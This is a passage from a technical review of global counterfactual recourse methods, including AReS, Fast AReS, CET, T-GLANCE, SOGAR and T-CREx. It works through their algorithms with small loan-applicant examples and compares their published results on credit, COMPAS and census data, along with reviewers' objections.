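The theorem guarantees little, so the case for AReS rests on its experiments. Rawal and Lakkaraju used three data sets: 7,214 defendants from Broward County in Florida with scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending; the 1,000 German loan applicants; and 18,876 defendants in bail decisions from an unnamed county. They trained the models on half of each data set and used the other half both to build the summaries and to score them. The results therefore show how well the rules fit the people whose records were used to build them, not how well they would fit new applicants. Half the German records would contain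 only about 150 rejected people, by Ley and colleagues' estimate in the GLOBE-CE paper, so a summary of 20 rules would have fewer than eight people per rule on average.

No earlier method produced summaries, so Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS with methods that give each person separate advice. One of these, AR, was developed by Ustun and colleagues and works only on linear models. For other models, Rawal and Lakkaraju ran AR on linear approximations, fitting either one around each person (AR-LIME) or one for each cluster of similar people (AR-KMeans). The last method, FACE, looks for changes that follow a feasible path through the data. The table gives effectiveness in percent, first for AReS and then for the best individual method.

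| Model | COMPAS | German credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 3 layers | 99.4 / 99.4 | 78.2 / 50.3 | 96.8 / 92.2 |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 98.7 / 99.7 | 83.0 / 68.3 | 96.2 / 92.3 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 76.2 / 60.1 | 58.3 / 24.4 | 97.8 / 93.0 |
| Random forest | 72.4 / 65.9 | 39.9 / 31.3 | 97.1 / 92.4 |
| Logistic regression | 99.5 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Support vector machine | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

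AReS did better than the best individual method in ten of the 12 comparisons on non-linear models (the first four rows), although advice fitted to each person should do at least as well as a few shared rules. This is probably because AR-LIME and AR-KMeans look for changes that would satisfy a linear approximation of the model, which can be badly wrong, while AReS checks its rules on the model itself. On the credit data, AR-LIME's advice worked for 10% of people with the smaller network and for nobody with the larger one. On linear models, where AR needs no approximation, its advice worked for everyone.

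A NeurIPS conference reviewer asked why Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper left out an existing individual method that works on any model and in theory finds the best recourse. Without that comparison, the table shows that a short summary can be effective, but not that summaries are better than individual advice.

The summary did worst on the random forest for the credit data, where its advice worked for only 39.87% of the rejected applicants, far below the 85% that the tuning procedure aimed for. The individual methods did even worse, so working advice may have been hard to find for this model. Still, a bank relying on the summary would have had no useful advice for about six in ten of these applicants.

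AReS also had the lowest mean feature cost in every comparison, but the reviewers' objections are more damaging to this result. AR provably finds the lowest-cost action on a linear model, yet for logistic regression on the COMPAS data the paper reports a cost of 5.41 for AR and 4.02 for AReS. The same reviewer called this comparison misleading and suspected that AR had run with too few bins. The measure may also have contributed to the gap, because mean feature cost ignores how far a feature moves. A method that looks for small changes can therefore score badly even if there was no easier route to find.

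Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the feature costs at random instead of getting them from people. For every pair of features, they drew a random probability that one was harder to change than the other. The lowest cost in their tables is therefore the lowest only according to these random values. Another reviewer asked why they had not tested this part of the method with real users. They replied with further results, but the experiments in the paper still use random draws. A third reviewer asked why the objective needed two cost terms when most earlier work had used one.

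Rawal and Lakkaraju argue that readers can manage 10 to 15 rules, the number at which effectiveness levelled off. A reviewer contrasted this with the limit of seven items, plus or minus two, in George Miller's 1956 paper on human information processing.

The reviewer also asked why a rule should have two levels when one longer condition can define the same subgroup. Logically, the reviewer was right, since "for foreign workers: if no job" applies to the same people as "if foreign worker and no job". Lakkaraju and Caruana had already acknowledged in 2017 that two-level rules can express no more than other rule formats, but they argued that nesting gives more accurate summaries for the same length. Nesting also helps in an audit because it puts all the rules for foreign workers in one block and all the rules for citizens in another. This benefit only supports a particular layout, however, and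 the reply only partly convinced the reviewer. The conference accepted the paper and asked Rawal and Lakkaraju to highlight its limitations and tone down claims such as "first ever".

### Making the search faster

When Ley and colleagues tried to use AReS in 2022, they found it too slow. They also found an error in the definition of its search space. Rawal and Lakkaraju, who had described a summary as a selection from pairs of conditions, confirmed in correspondence that every rule needs three. A direct search over *n* candidate conditions must therefore check *n*³ combinations, which is a billion for a thousand conditions.

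The faster version, which later became known as Fast AReS, takes a shortcut at each of the three stages.

**Building the candidates.** A condition can appear in the inner "if" or the "then" only if another condition uses exactly the same features. If "citizen and low debt" had missed the threshold in the example above, "foreign worker and low debt" would have had no partner, and the program could have skipped it for those two parts of the rule. Skipping such conditions saves time without changing the list of rules.

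Ley and colleagues also tried a different way of finding the "then" states. For each pair of outer and inner conditions, the program runs apriori again on just the features in the inner "if". With a low enough threshold, any state that occurs in the data can become a "then" state. This helps most with numerical features, because splitting several of them into ten bins each leaves few combinations common enough to pass a general threshold.

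**Testing the candidates.** The original method scores every rule before the search begins, while Fast AReS stops after a fixed number. On the German credit data, a support threshold of 22% produced 119,708 rules in 40 seconds. Testing them all took another 300 seconds and showed that together they could help 84% of the affected people. The rules tested in the first five seconds could already help 84%. Raising the threshold until the list was equally short left rules that could help only 27%.

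**Choosing the summary.** The final search was the slowest part. With 20 rules in the summary and 119,708 candidates, there are about 160 million ways to add one rule and drop up to three in a single step. Fast AReS sorts the tested rules by effectiveness and passes only the best to the search. This could in principle discard a rule that helps a few people no other rule reaches.

With these changes, Ley and colleagues reached in five minutes a level of effectiveness that had taken AReS 45 minutes on the German data and over 18 hours on HELOC, a set of home equity credit applications with 23 numerical features. Both versions explained small neural networks, and both built and tested their rules on the same records.

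The comparison measures only effectiveness, because Ley and colleagues set the weights on both cost terms to zero. They also removed the repeated runs and the exchanges that drop several rules from both versions, after finding that neither step improved the results much. The proof by Lee and colleagues depends on those steps, so neither version kept the formal guarantee, but this was a very small loss because the guarantee was weak. Ley and colleagues considered such guarantees "largely a misdirection of efforts", since a proof that the search ends in polynomial time is little help when the list of candidates is huge.

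They also tried a simpler objective, effectiveness minus a weight times the mean cost over successes. It has one weight to set instead of four and counts people instead of rules. Unless the weight on cost were high, it would reward the second rule for applicant 7, which the original objective rejects.

Making AReS faster also improved its results. In the GLOBE-CE paper, the original AReS helped at most 5.4% of the affected people on HELOC after nearly three hours, while Fast AReS helped between 28% and 92%, depending on the model, in about two minutes. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods, still reports that AReS frequently fails. The shortcuts also keep the two-level format, and Chatzis and colleagues criticise AReS because it can give one person several actions and another none.

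## Can each person be given exactly one subgroup and one action?

Suppose a lending model has rejected six applicants. An auditor is considering two actions for them: asking for a smaller loan (cost 1) and finding a guarantor (cost 3). The table shows which action would get each applicant approved.

| Applicant | Job | Home | Smaller loan (cost 1) | Guarantor (cost 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Rents | Works | Works |
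| 2 | Yes | Owns | Works | Works |
| 3 | No | Rents | Fails | Works |
| 4 | No | Rents | Fails | Works |
| 5 | No | Rents | Fails | Works |
| 6 | No | Owns | Fails | Works |

If the auditor writes two separate rules, "if employed, ask for a smaller loan" and "if renting, find a guarantor", applicant 1 gets two pieces of advice and applicant 6 gets none. Any summary made of independent rules, including those AReS produces, can have this defect.

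A decision tree gives each person exactly one subgroup and one action. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer leads either to another question or to a final subgroup, called a leaf, which has one action. Everyone can answer every question, so everyone reaches exactly one leaf. A tree with the single question "do you have a job?" could assign "smaller loan" to people with jobs and "guarantor" to everyone else. These actions would work for all six people at a total cost of 14, compared with 18 if they all had to find a guarantor.

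Coverage is then always 100%, but the advice can still fail. If the leaf for people without a job assigned "smaller loan", applicants 3 to 6 would each have exactly one action, but none of them would get the loan. A tree can therefore give a useless rule to people whom AReS leaves without a rule.

It is also debatable whether giving a person several actions is a defect. Bewley and colleagues argue that a range of options makes it more likely that one will be practical for the person, which is a good reason to show customers more than one. But an organisation deciding who goes on which training course needs a single action for each person, and the tree methods are mainly useful for decisions like this.

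### Counterfactual Explanation Trees

The first tree method, CET, follows from two requirements that Kanamori and colleagues set for group assignments: transparency (readable reasons) and consistency (reasons that do not conflict). A tree meets both because the answers leading to a leaf are the reason for its action and each person reaches only one leaf. A consistent tree can still treat groups unequally, since its rules can require a guarantor from women and nothing from men.

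CET has to divide people into groups and find one good action for each group. For a given group, it looks for the action with the lowest cost plus γ times the failures. Suppose γ is 5 and the auditor adds up costs and failures over people. For the four applicants without a job, "smaller loan" scores 4 + 5 × 4 = 24 and "guarantor" scores 12, so their leaf gets "guarantor". For the two with a job, "smaller loan" scores 2 and "guarantor" scores 6, so their leaf gets "smaller loan". The whole tree scores 12 + 2 = 14.

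Dividing the applicants by home ownership instead would leave the total at 18, the same as with no split, because "Guarantor" has the lower score among both renters and owners. CET also adds a penalty for each leaf, so in this example it would split by job only if the penalty were below 4.

With dozens of features, there are far too many trees to score them all. CET therefore uses stochastic local search, which randomly alters a tree and uses the score to decide which changes to keep. The CEL benchmark includes a version of the program by Kanamori and colleagues, which by default allows 1,000 rounds of search, three questions in a row and five bins per numerical feature. This search can find a good tree, but it doesn't show how much better the best tree would be.

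Kanamori and colleagues report that experiments and user studies favoured CET over existing methods. Two later groups, both with a rival method to present, also tested it. Kavouras and colleagues limited every method to four actions and found the following for CET across three types of model:

| Data | Effectiveness of CET | Mean cost (bins moved) |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 97–100% | 1.6–2.7 |
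| Credit card default | 86–100% | 3.8–6.3 |
| HELOC | 87–100% | 3.6–12.5 |
| COMPAS | 58–73% | 1.0–1.2 |
| Census income | No result after 20 hours | – |

The slowest of the completed runs took 17,000 seconds, almost five hours. In tests by Chatzis and colleagues, CET took two and a half to seven and a half minutes on three smaller data sets but again failed to finish on the census data, this time within a one-hour limit.

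The two groups report very different results for CET on the German credit data, where Chatzis and colleagues found that it helped only 56% to 75% of the affected people. The groups used different settings and cost functions, which changes how many failures CET allows in exchange for less effort. The definition of effectiveness may also matter. Kavouras and colleagues count a person as helped if any action in the summary works for that person. If they applied this definition to trees, a tree would get credit even when the action that worked belonged to another leaf. In the example, a tree that assigned "guarantor" to the employed and "smaller loan" to everyone else would score 100%, although its advice would fail for four of the six people.

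### T-GLANCE: the auditor chooses the questions

T-GLANCE, the tree-based half of the GLANCE framework by Kavouras and colleagues, lets the user choose which features the tree may use to divide people. An auditor who wants to compare men with women can therefore avoid a tree that divides them by home ownership. The program can also suggest features based on their importance to the model.

T-GLANCE starts with all affected people in one group and computes the group's centroid, an average record. It then runs an ordinary counterfactual method to find several different actions that would work for this average person. It tries each action on everyone in the group and keeps the one that works for the most people.

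Next, the program tries each permitted question by splitting the group, finding an action for each part in the same way, and comparing the average effectiveness of the parts with that of the whole group. It adds the question with the largest gain to the tree. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite direction, which would select the worst question, but this is probably a slip because the text calls the quantity a gain.) The program continues level by level until it reaches the maximum number of leaves, runs out of features, or finds that every further question would reduce effectiveness.

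This is much simpler than searching over whole trees, but T-GLANCE never changes a question after choosing it. The average also gives both parts equal weight, whatever their size. Suppose one question divides 200 people into a group of 180, of whom 144 can be helped, and a group of 20, who can all be helped. The average of 80% and 100% is 90%. Another question divides them into two groups of 100, and 85 people in each can be helped, for an average of 85%. T-GLANCE would choose the first question, even though it allows 164 people to be helped and the second allows 170.

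Cost doesn't affect either choice. Both actions work for every employed applicant in the example, and the published criterion doesn't favour the one with a cost of 1 over the one with a cost of 3. T-GLANCE's code, in the humancompatible.explain package, likewise imports a function for selecting the action with maximum effectiveness. Costs will be low only if the candidate actions have low costs, which depends on the counterfactual method the user chooses.

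Even so, with at most four actions, T-GLANCE was between 94.6% and 100% effective on five data sets, including the census data, with three models each. Most runs took less than five minutes, and the longest took about 14. In five of the 12 comparisons with CET, T-GLANCE did at least as well on both effectiveness and cost and better on at least one. CET did so once (97.3% effectiveness at a cost of 1.58, against 97.0% at 1.59). In the other six, one method was more effective and the other had a lower cost. The doubt about how Kavouras and colleagues scored trees also applies to T-GLANCE's figures.

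### How SOGAR prepares the problem

CET and T-GLANCE each return one tree, with no guarantee that it is the best. SOGAR, by Chatzis and colleagues, finds the exact Pareto front of cost and failures for all trees up to a given depth. To do this, it first turns everything it searches into finite lists.

An action combines up to three edits, each of which flips a yes-or-no feature, changes one category to another, or moves a number up or down by some number of bins. The user can rule out changes to features such as age, sex and race, and can limit the direction of a change, for example by excluding actions that lower a person's income. In the experiments, these limits still left more than 90,000 actions for the German credit data and more than 100,000 for the census data. Data from a bank's marketing campaign, in which the researchers had made 65% of the features unchangeable, had about 5,000.

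Before building any tree, SOGAR applies every action to every affected person and stores in a table the cost, measured as the maximum percentile shift, and whether the model still returns the unfavourable output. The same person and action come up in a huge number of possible trees, so the search can look up the stored result instead of running the model again. For one model of the census data, with 19,199 affected people in the training set, the table had around 1.9 billion entries.

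SOGAR turns each category into a yes-or-no feature and divides numerical features into bins, whose edges become the possible thresholds. This gives the census data 161 yes-or-no features. SOGAR uses them only to divide people into subgroups. It calculates costs and failures from the original records, so coarse bins limit the possible subgroups but don't distort those calculations.

By default, a tree has a depth of three, so nobody answers more than three questions, and each leaf must contain at least 50 affected people, or 500 for the census data.

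### Finding the front by merging leaves

Checking every tree is still infeasible. With 100,000 actions and eight leaves, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to assign actions to the leaves even after all the questions are fixed.

SOGAR avoids this by using the fact that a tree's total cost and total failures are sums over its leaves, and that each leaf's contribution depends only on the people in it. The best options for one branch are therefore the same whatever happens in the other. For a set of affected people *X*, the front can be built up from smaller ones:

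front(*X*, 0) = the non-dominated pairs (total cost, failures) over all actions

front(*X*, *d*) = the non-dominated sums *u* + *v* over all questions *q*, with *u* from front(*X*_yes, *d* − 1) and *v* from front(*X*_no, *d* − 1),

where *X*_yes and *X*_no are the people who answer *q* with yes and no.

For example, with a depth of one, there are two possible questions for the six applicants. Each pair below gives the total cost, then the number of failures.

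| Question and answer | Applicants | Smaller loan | Guarantor | Pairs to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job: yes | 1, 2 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Has a job: no | 3, 4, 5, 6 | (4, 4) | (12, 0) | Both |
| Owns a home: yes | 2, 6 | (2, 1) | (6, 0) | Both |
| Owns a home: no | 1, 3, 4, 5 | (4, 3) | (12, 0) | Both |

In the first row, "guarantor" costs more than "smaller loan" and helps no one extra, so it drops out at once. Adding the remaining pairs for the job question gives two trees:

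- (2, 0) + (4, 4) = (6, 4)
- (2, 0) + (12, 0) = (14, 0)

The question about home ownership gives four:

- (2, 1) + (4, 3) = (6, 4)
- (6, 0) + (4, 3) = (10, 3)
- (2, 1) + (12, 0) = (14, 1)
- (6, 0) + (12, 0) = (18, 0)

The pair (14, 0) dominates both (14, 1) and (18, 0), so the front is (6, 4), (10, 3) and (14, 0). An auditor can choose between failing four people at a cost of 6, three at a cost of 10, and nobody at a cost of 14.

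Like the middle rows in the ten-applicant example, (10, 3) is never the best choice under a weighted sum such as CET's. SOGAR still lists it, and the auditor can decide whether it is of interest.

For deeper trees, the program repeats the same step, finding a depth-one front for each subgroup, merging those into depth-two fronts, and so on. It stores each subgroup's results for reuse, since "employed renters" are the same people whether the tree splits on employment or housing first. It also uses bounds to skip subgroups that cannot improve the front.

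The proof that this finds the whole front relies on STreeD, a framework for optimal decision trees published by van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović in 2023. They showed that dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored solutions to smaller problems, is exact for any task that meets certain conditions. Chatzis and colleagues showed that recourse trees meet them. The main step is to show that if one pair dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on both cost and failures and better on one of them, it still does after the same third pair is added to both. Any tree that uses a dominated option in one branch can therefore be improved by replacing that option, so it is safe to drop it early. The other conditions hold because a leaf's score depends only on who reaches it and which action they get.

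Some sensible requirements would be harder to fit into this scheme. For example, if an organisation could run only three programmes, the auditor might allow only three different actions in the whole tree. The choice of action in one leaf would then affect which actions were still available in another, so the program could no longer treat the branches separately while tracking only cost and failures.

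### How SOGAR did on four data sets

Chatzis and colleagues compared SOGAR with five earlier methods on four datasets: about 1,400 employees who might leave their jobs, the 1,000 German loan applicants, 4,500 customers in the bank's marketing campaign, and roughly 50,000 people in the census data. For each dataset, they explained a neural network and two models that combine many decision trees, one built with XGBoost and the other with LightGBM. The results are averages from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and leaves out a different one each time. The table shows effectiveness and mean cost for SOGAR, CET and GLANCE. The SOGAR results are for the tree with the lowest sum of mean cost and failure rate.

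| Data and model | SOGAR | CET | GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, neural network | >99%, 0.05 | 90%, 0.30 | >99%, 0.54 |
| Employees, XGBoost | 98%, 0.23 | 83%, 0.40 | 98%, 0.56 |
| Employees, LightGBM | 93%, 0.30 | 42%, 0.26 | 92%, 0.62 |
| German credit, neural network | 100%, 0.02 | 56%, 0.04 | >99%, 0.47 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 98%, 0.09 | 75%, 0.12 | >99%, 0.50 |
| German credit, LightGBM | 97%, 0.11 | 69%, 0.13 | >99%, 0.52 |
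| Bank marketing, neural network | 71%, 0.17 | 40%, 0.27 | >99%, 0.65 |
| Bank marketing, XGBoost | 74%, 0.21 | 76%, 0.51 | 97%, 0.69 |
| Bank marketing, LightGBM | 94%, 0.19 | 99%, 0.60 | >99%, 0.71 |
| Census, neural network | 97%, 0.03 | Over 1 hour | 100%, 0.96 |
| Census, XGBoost | 66%, 0.30 | Over 1 hour | >99%, 0.96 |
| Census, LightGBM | 83%, 0.35 | Over 1 hour | >99%, 0.93 |

SOGAR had the lowest sum in all 12 cases. The comparison with CET is the most informative, because CET also builds trees and tries to minimise cost plus failures. SOGAR's sum was lower by 0.25 to 0.47 in the nine cases where CET finished. For the neural network on the German data, CET's advice failed for 44% of the affected people, although a tree existed that helped everyone at half the cost. The two methods do not consider exactly the same actions, but a gap this large suggests that CET's random search often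 stops far from the best tree. CET's results also varied much more. On the employee data with LightGBM, its effectiveness had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across the ten folds, compared with 2 for SOGAR.

How SOGAR compares with GLANCE depends on the dataset. For the employees and the German applicants, SOGAR helped about as many people at a far lower recourse cost. On the bank and census data, GLANCE helped more people with every model, by more than 15 percentage points in four of the six cases. With XGBoost on the census data, the SOGAR tree in the table fails for about a third of the affected people. An auditor who thinks a failure matters twice as much as the equal weighting implies would prefer GLANCE's summary to that tree. The front also contains trees that fail for fewer people, but the comparison does not give their costs, which this auditor would need.

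Chatzis and colleagues write that SOGAR had the lowest cost on every data set except the employee data. Their results contain another exception. T-CREx had a lower mean cost than SOGAR, 0.28, on the census data with LightGBM, but its advice failed for 96% of people, so this hardly counts against SOGAR.

**Running time.** SOGAR took between 26 seconds and 21 minutes, and GLANCE took less than a minute. SOGAR's speed depends heavily on a graphics card, which adds up costs and failures for many actions at once. Explaining the neural network for the German data took 28 seconds with the card and 668 seconds on a single processor thread. The single-threaded version ran for more than an hour on the bank and census data. Without parallel computing, SOGAR would therefore have missed the deadline on the bank data, where CET finished in about six minutes.

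**People left out of the search.** With tens of thousands of actions to choose from, SOGAR could easily pick one that happens to suit only the 50 people in a leaf. Chatzis and colleagues checked this by applying every tree on one front to employees whose records the search had not used. When each tree's cost and failure rate were plotted as a point on axes from 0 to 1, the point moved by an average distance of 0.04. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one model of a small data set. On the much larger census data, the failure rate averaged over the front was higher for new people than for those in the training data, by 0.4 percentage points for women and 1.2 for men.

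**Stopping early.** The user can set a time limit and take the best trees found so far, though these may not be on the true front. With LightGBM, SOGAR came within 12% to 16% of the final sum in ten seconds on the three smaller data sets, and within 8% in a minute. On the census data, it had found no tree after a minute but was within 6% after 200 seconds.

### Optimal among which trees?

"Optimal" here means that no other tree allowed by the user's settings does better on the people in the sample. Some of those settings matter a lot. In each row below, SOGAR found an exact front for the same LightGBM model of the census data, and the figures are for the tree with the lowest sum.

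| Depth | Edits per action | Effectiveness | Mean cost | Sum | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 3 | 80% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 51 seconds |
| 3 | Up to 3 | 83% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 21 minutes |
| 4 | Up to 3 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 4.4 hours |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 56% | 0.40 | 0.84 | 9 minutes |

A tree of depth two, with at most four subgroups, is nearly as good as one of depth three and is easier for an auditor to read. It still had a lower sum than every rival method on every data set. The number of changes allowed per action matters far more than the depth of the tree. Limiting actions to two changes raises the share of affected people whose advice fails from 17% to 44%.

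That third edit often adds nothing to the cost in SOGAR, because its cost function counts only the largest change. But a person might find it harder to change job, hours and savings all at once than to make only the largest of those changes. If each edit added to the cost, the optimal trees could be quite different.

The number of bins had a smaller effect in the one case Chatzis and colleagues tested. By default, SOGAR divides each numerical feature into 10 to 50 bins. Using only five for the employee data raised the sum from 0.37 to 0.39 and cut the time by almost two-thirds. But the collection leaves out any threshold or raise that falls between two bin edges, however well it would work.

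The minimum leaf size also rules out some trees. On the census data, a group of 400 people who need a different action from the rest cannot have its own leaf. The limit is even more restrictive on the German data. If the model rejects about 30% of applicants, each training set has around 270 affected people, enough for at most five leaves of 50.

Even within the collection, more than one tree can be best. In the example, two trees with different questions had the same pair (6, 4) because both gave everyone the same action, and a front of cost and failure pairs needs only one of them. In real data, a tree that divides people by marital status could tie with one that divides them by sex, and an auditor who saw only the first might never think to compare men with women.

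## Can a rule describe where to end up instead of what to change?

The tree methods give everyone in a leaf the same change, such as "earn £5,000 more", so people who start with different incomes end up with different incomes. A rule can instead say where to end up and let each person make whatever change gets them there. In the earlier example of ten applicants, a single action had to be "earn £8,000 more" to work for everyone. The rule "reach the threshold" also works for all ten, but the average increase is £3,600, the same as with individual advice.

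Each rule in T-CREx (Trees for Counterfactual Rule Explanation), by Bewley and colleagues, describes a destination, which is a region of feature space where the model usually gives the wanted output. A metarule describes a second region, containing the people for whom that destination is the best one available. AReS rules also specify a state to reach, but they define it using bins fixed in advance. T-CREx takes its boundaries from a decision tree fitted to the model's outputs, so they can fall wherever the outputs change.

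### Forerunners that explain one person at a time

LORE, the method by Guidotti and colleagues that produces descriptive and counterfactual rules together, first generates about 1,000 records similar to the person's own. A genetic algorithm copies the person's record, mixes and alters the copies over ten rounds, and keeps the most suitable. Half the search is for similar records with the same output, and half is for similar ones with the opposite output. LORE then fits a small decision tree to these records. Every path through the tree that ends in the opposite output is a possible counterfactual rule, and LORE keeps the paths with the fewest conditions the person doesn't meet.

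In one of the paper's examples, a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. LORE's small decision tree has four paths to approval. One requires only an income above 900 and another only a different type of job, while the other two require the applicant to be over 25 and to make one further change. LORE returns the first two. Following either will change the tree's output, but the model may still refuse the loan.

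The doctoral thesis *Explanation Sets* (2023) describes RF-OCSE, a method for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. RF-OCSE partly merges the forest's trees into one and extracts a set of counterfactuals from the result. Among the methods in the thesis's experiments that produce such sets, only RF-OCSE gave explanations that always changed the output.

Both methods explain each person separately, so neither produces a summary.

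### Which regions qualify

A T-CREx region is a box with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, either of which may be infinite. To qualify as a rule, a region *R* must have a feasibility (the share of all records that fall inside it) of at least ρ and an accuracy (the share of its records that get the wanted output) of at least τ. In the main experiments, ρ was 2% and τ was either 90% or 99%. T-CREx then keeps only maximal regions, those not inside a larger qualifying region. For example, if "income above £45,000" qualifies, T-CREx drops the narrower region that also requires low debt.

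To choose among the remaining regions for a person *x*, T-CREx minimises the number of changes and uses feasibility to break ties:

cost(*x*, *R*) = number of features on which *x* is outside the limits of *R* − feasibility(*R*).

### The seven steps, with a hundred applicants

Suppose a lending model has approved 50 of 100 applicants, and an auditor sets ρ at 5% and τ at 90%. T-CREx first fits a decision tree to the model's outputs. This tree is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model, but T-CREx uses it only to generate candidate regions. Every node is a candidate, including nodes that are split further, so a tree with five leaves gives nine candidate regions.

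| Region | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Income above £45,000 | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Income above £45,000, debt up to £30,000 | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| Income above £45,000, debt above £30,000 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Income up to £45,000 | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Income up to £45,000, debt up to £5,000 | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Income £25,000–£45,000, debt up to £5,000 | 30 | 29 (97%) |
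| Income up to £25,000, debt up to £5,000 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Income up to £45,000, debt above £5,000 | 40 | 2 (5%) |

The second step is to find the maximal regions. Three regions reach 90%, but one (income above £45,000, debt up to £30,000) lies inside another, so T-CREx drops it. That leaves two rules: "high income" (income above £45,000) and "low debt" (income £25,000–£45,000, debt up to £5,000).

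Third, T-CREx extends every limit in these rules across the whole feature space to form a grid. Here the limits are £25,000 and £45,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, so the grid has six cells, from three income ranges and two debt ranges.

Fourth, it picks one arbitrary point in each cell and works out which rule has the lowest cost there.

| Income | Debt | Cost of "high income" | Cost of "low debt" | Best rule |
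|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £25,000 | Up to £5,000 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | Low debt |
| Up to £25,000 | Above £5,000 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | High income |
| £25,000–£45,000 | Up to £5,000 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | Low debt |
| £25,000–£45,000 | Above £5,000 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | Low debt |
| Above £45,000 | Up to £5,000 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | High income |
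| Above £45,000 | Above £5,000 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | High income |

One point per cell is enough because the best rule is the same throughout the cell. No rule's limits pass through the inside of a cell, so two people in the same cell are on the same side of every limit. They fail the same conditions and need to change the same features to reach any given rule. A region's feasibility is the same for everyone. Both parts of each rule's cost are therefore equal for the two people, so the same rule has the lowest cost for both.

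The fifth step merges cells that share a best rule. T-CREx fits a second tree to the chosen points, this time to predict the best rule, and allows it to split only at the existing limits. In the example, the six cells become four metarules, which together with the two rules make up the global summary, the sixth step:

- Income above £45,000: already in the "high income" region.
- Income up to £45,000, debt up to £5,000: have an income of £25,000 to £45,000, while keeping debt at £5,000 or less.
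- Income £25,000–£45,000, debt above £5,000: reduce debt to £5,000 or less, while keeping income between £25,000 and £45,000.
- Income up to £25,000, debt above £5,000: raise income above £45,000.

The last step is to look up an individual. It takes three comparisons to find that an applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £12,000 falls under the third metarule. If the auditor later wants a different accuracy threshold, T-CREx can reuse the first tree and repeat only the steps after it.

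The "while keeping" conditions are part of the advice. If the applicant paid off the debt by selling a business and their income fell to £20,000, the "low debt" rule would no longer apply. The upper limit of £45,000 matters less. It is where the tree happened to split, and anyone who exceeds it enters the other region.

### Results on nine data sets

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on nine data sets of 768 to 30,718 records. Four of them (census income, COMPAS, credit card default and HELOC) also appear in other recourse research, while some of the others, such as measurements of banknotes and shellfish, have nothing to do with recourse. Every test used an XGBoost model and ten-fold cross-validation.

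Raising the accuracy threshold made the rules more accurate, but they also covered smaller regions, had more conditions and were harder to satisfy. The same thing happens in the example if the auditor raises τ from 90% to 95%. "High income" no longer qualifies, and the smaller region that also limits debt to £30,000 replaces it. An applicant who earns £20,000 and owes £40,000 now has to change two features instead of one to reach a target region.

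The number of trees had a less predictable effect. T-CREx can use a random forest as its surrogate, which gives it more regions to choose from. Going from two trees to 20 usually produced larger regions that required fewer changes, but a single tree often did better than two, in some cases by a wide margin. Bewley and colleagues believe this is because a single tree learns from all the data, while each tree in a forest learns from a random sample, but they did not test this explanation. Extra trees did not reliably improve accuracy, because T-CREx only requires regions to meet a minimum accuracy and uses the wider choice to find larger regions and fewer changes. Since more trees also meant more distinct rules and much longer running times, the researchers recommend starting with one, and they used one for the comparison with other methods.

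| Measure | Best method |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the region | T-CREx (99%) on eight data sets, AReS on one |
| Feasibility of the region | T-CREx (90%) on all nine |
| Fewest features to change | T-CREx (90%) on five |
| Fewest conditions in a rule | T-CREx (90%) on seven |
| Fewest distinct rules | T-CREx on eight |
| Running time | T-CREx on all nine |

T-CREx was much faster than AReS and RF-OCSE. Its two variants took 4.16 and 4.52 seconds in total to process every test record in every fold of all nine data sets. On HELOC, AReS took about 13 times that long, on average, for a single record. RF-OCSE was at least ten times slower than T-CREx on every data set, and its regions were often so narrow that they contained no test records.

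The settings put the rival methods at some disadvantage. AReS ran with at most eight rules and a support threshold of 5%, whereas Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed 20 rules and used 1%. The comparison also used a version of AReS without the shortcuts that Ley and colleagues had published two years earlier. RF-OCSE normally explains a forest directly, but here it used a ten-tree forest that imitated the XGBoost model, so its explanations were no longer guaranteed to change the XGBoost model's output. These choices probably don't account for a speed gap of several orders of magnitude, but they make the closer results less informative. More importantly, none of the six measures counts how many people would get the desired output by following the advice.

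### Advice to be younger

For the census data, T-CREx with a 90% threshold produced a summary of two rules and five metarules. They describe how to get a high-income prediction in terms of age, education, marital status and weekly working hours.

Bewley and colleagues consider an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. The rule for this person requires being married and having at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. If the same person were 55, the rule would require marriage, the degree and at least 41 hours of work. An auditor can see from the metarules that the difference is due to age, which would be hard to notice in two separate explanations. The first rule is flawed as advice, though, because a 45-year-old who starts a long part-time degree could turn 52 before finishing it.

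In a diabetes data set, 12 of the 23 test patients whom the model classified as diabetic received the rule "glucose at most 139.5 and age at most 30.5". Five of the 12 were young enough and needed to lower their glucose by 7.5 to 41.5 units. The other seven were too old, and six of them already had low enough glucose, so they failed the rule only because of their age, which they can't lower.

This can happen because T-CREx has no way to mark a feature as fixed. Becoming younger counts as one change, just like lowering glucose. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think the method could accommodate constraints without major changes. The grid supports this view because everyone in a cell is on the same side of each limit, so either all of them would need to become younger or none would. T-CREx could therefore penalize that change heavily enough to rule it out without dividing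 the cell, though some cells might then have no acceptable rule.

### The amount of change, and the number of cells

The cost function also doesn't measure how far a person has to move. In the example, an applicant who earns £44,000 and owes £40,000 is told to pay off £35,000, because the "low debt" region has more people in it. Earning just over £1,000 more would have put the applicant in the "high income" region.

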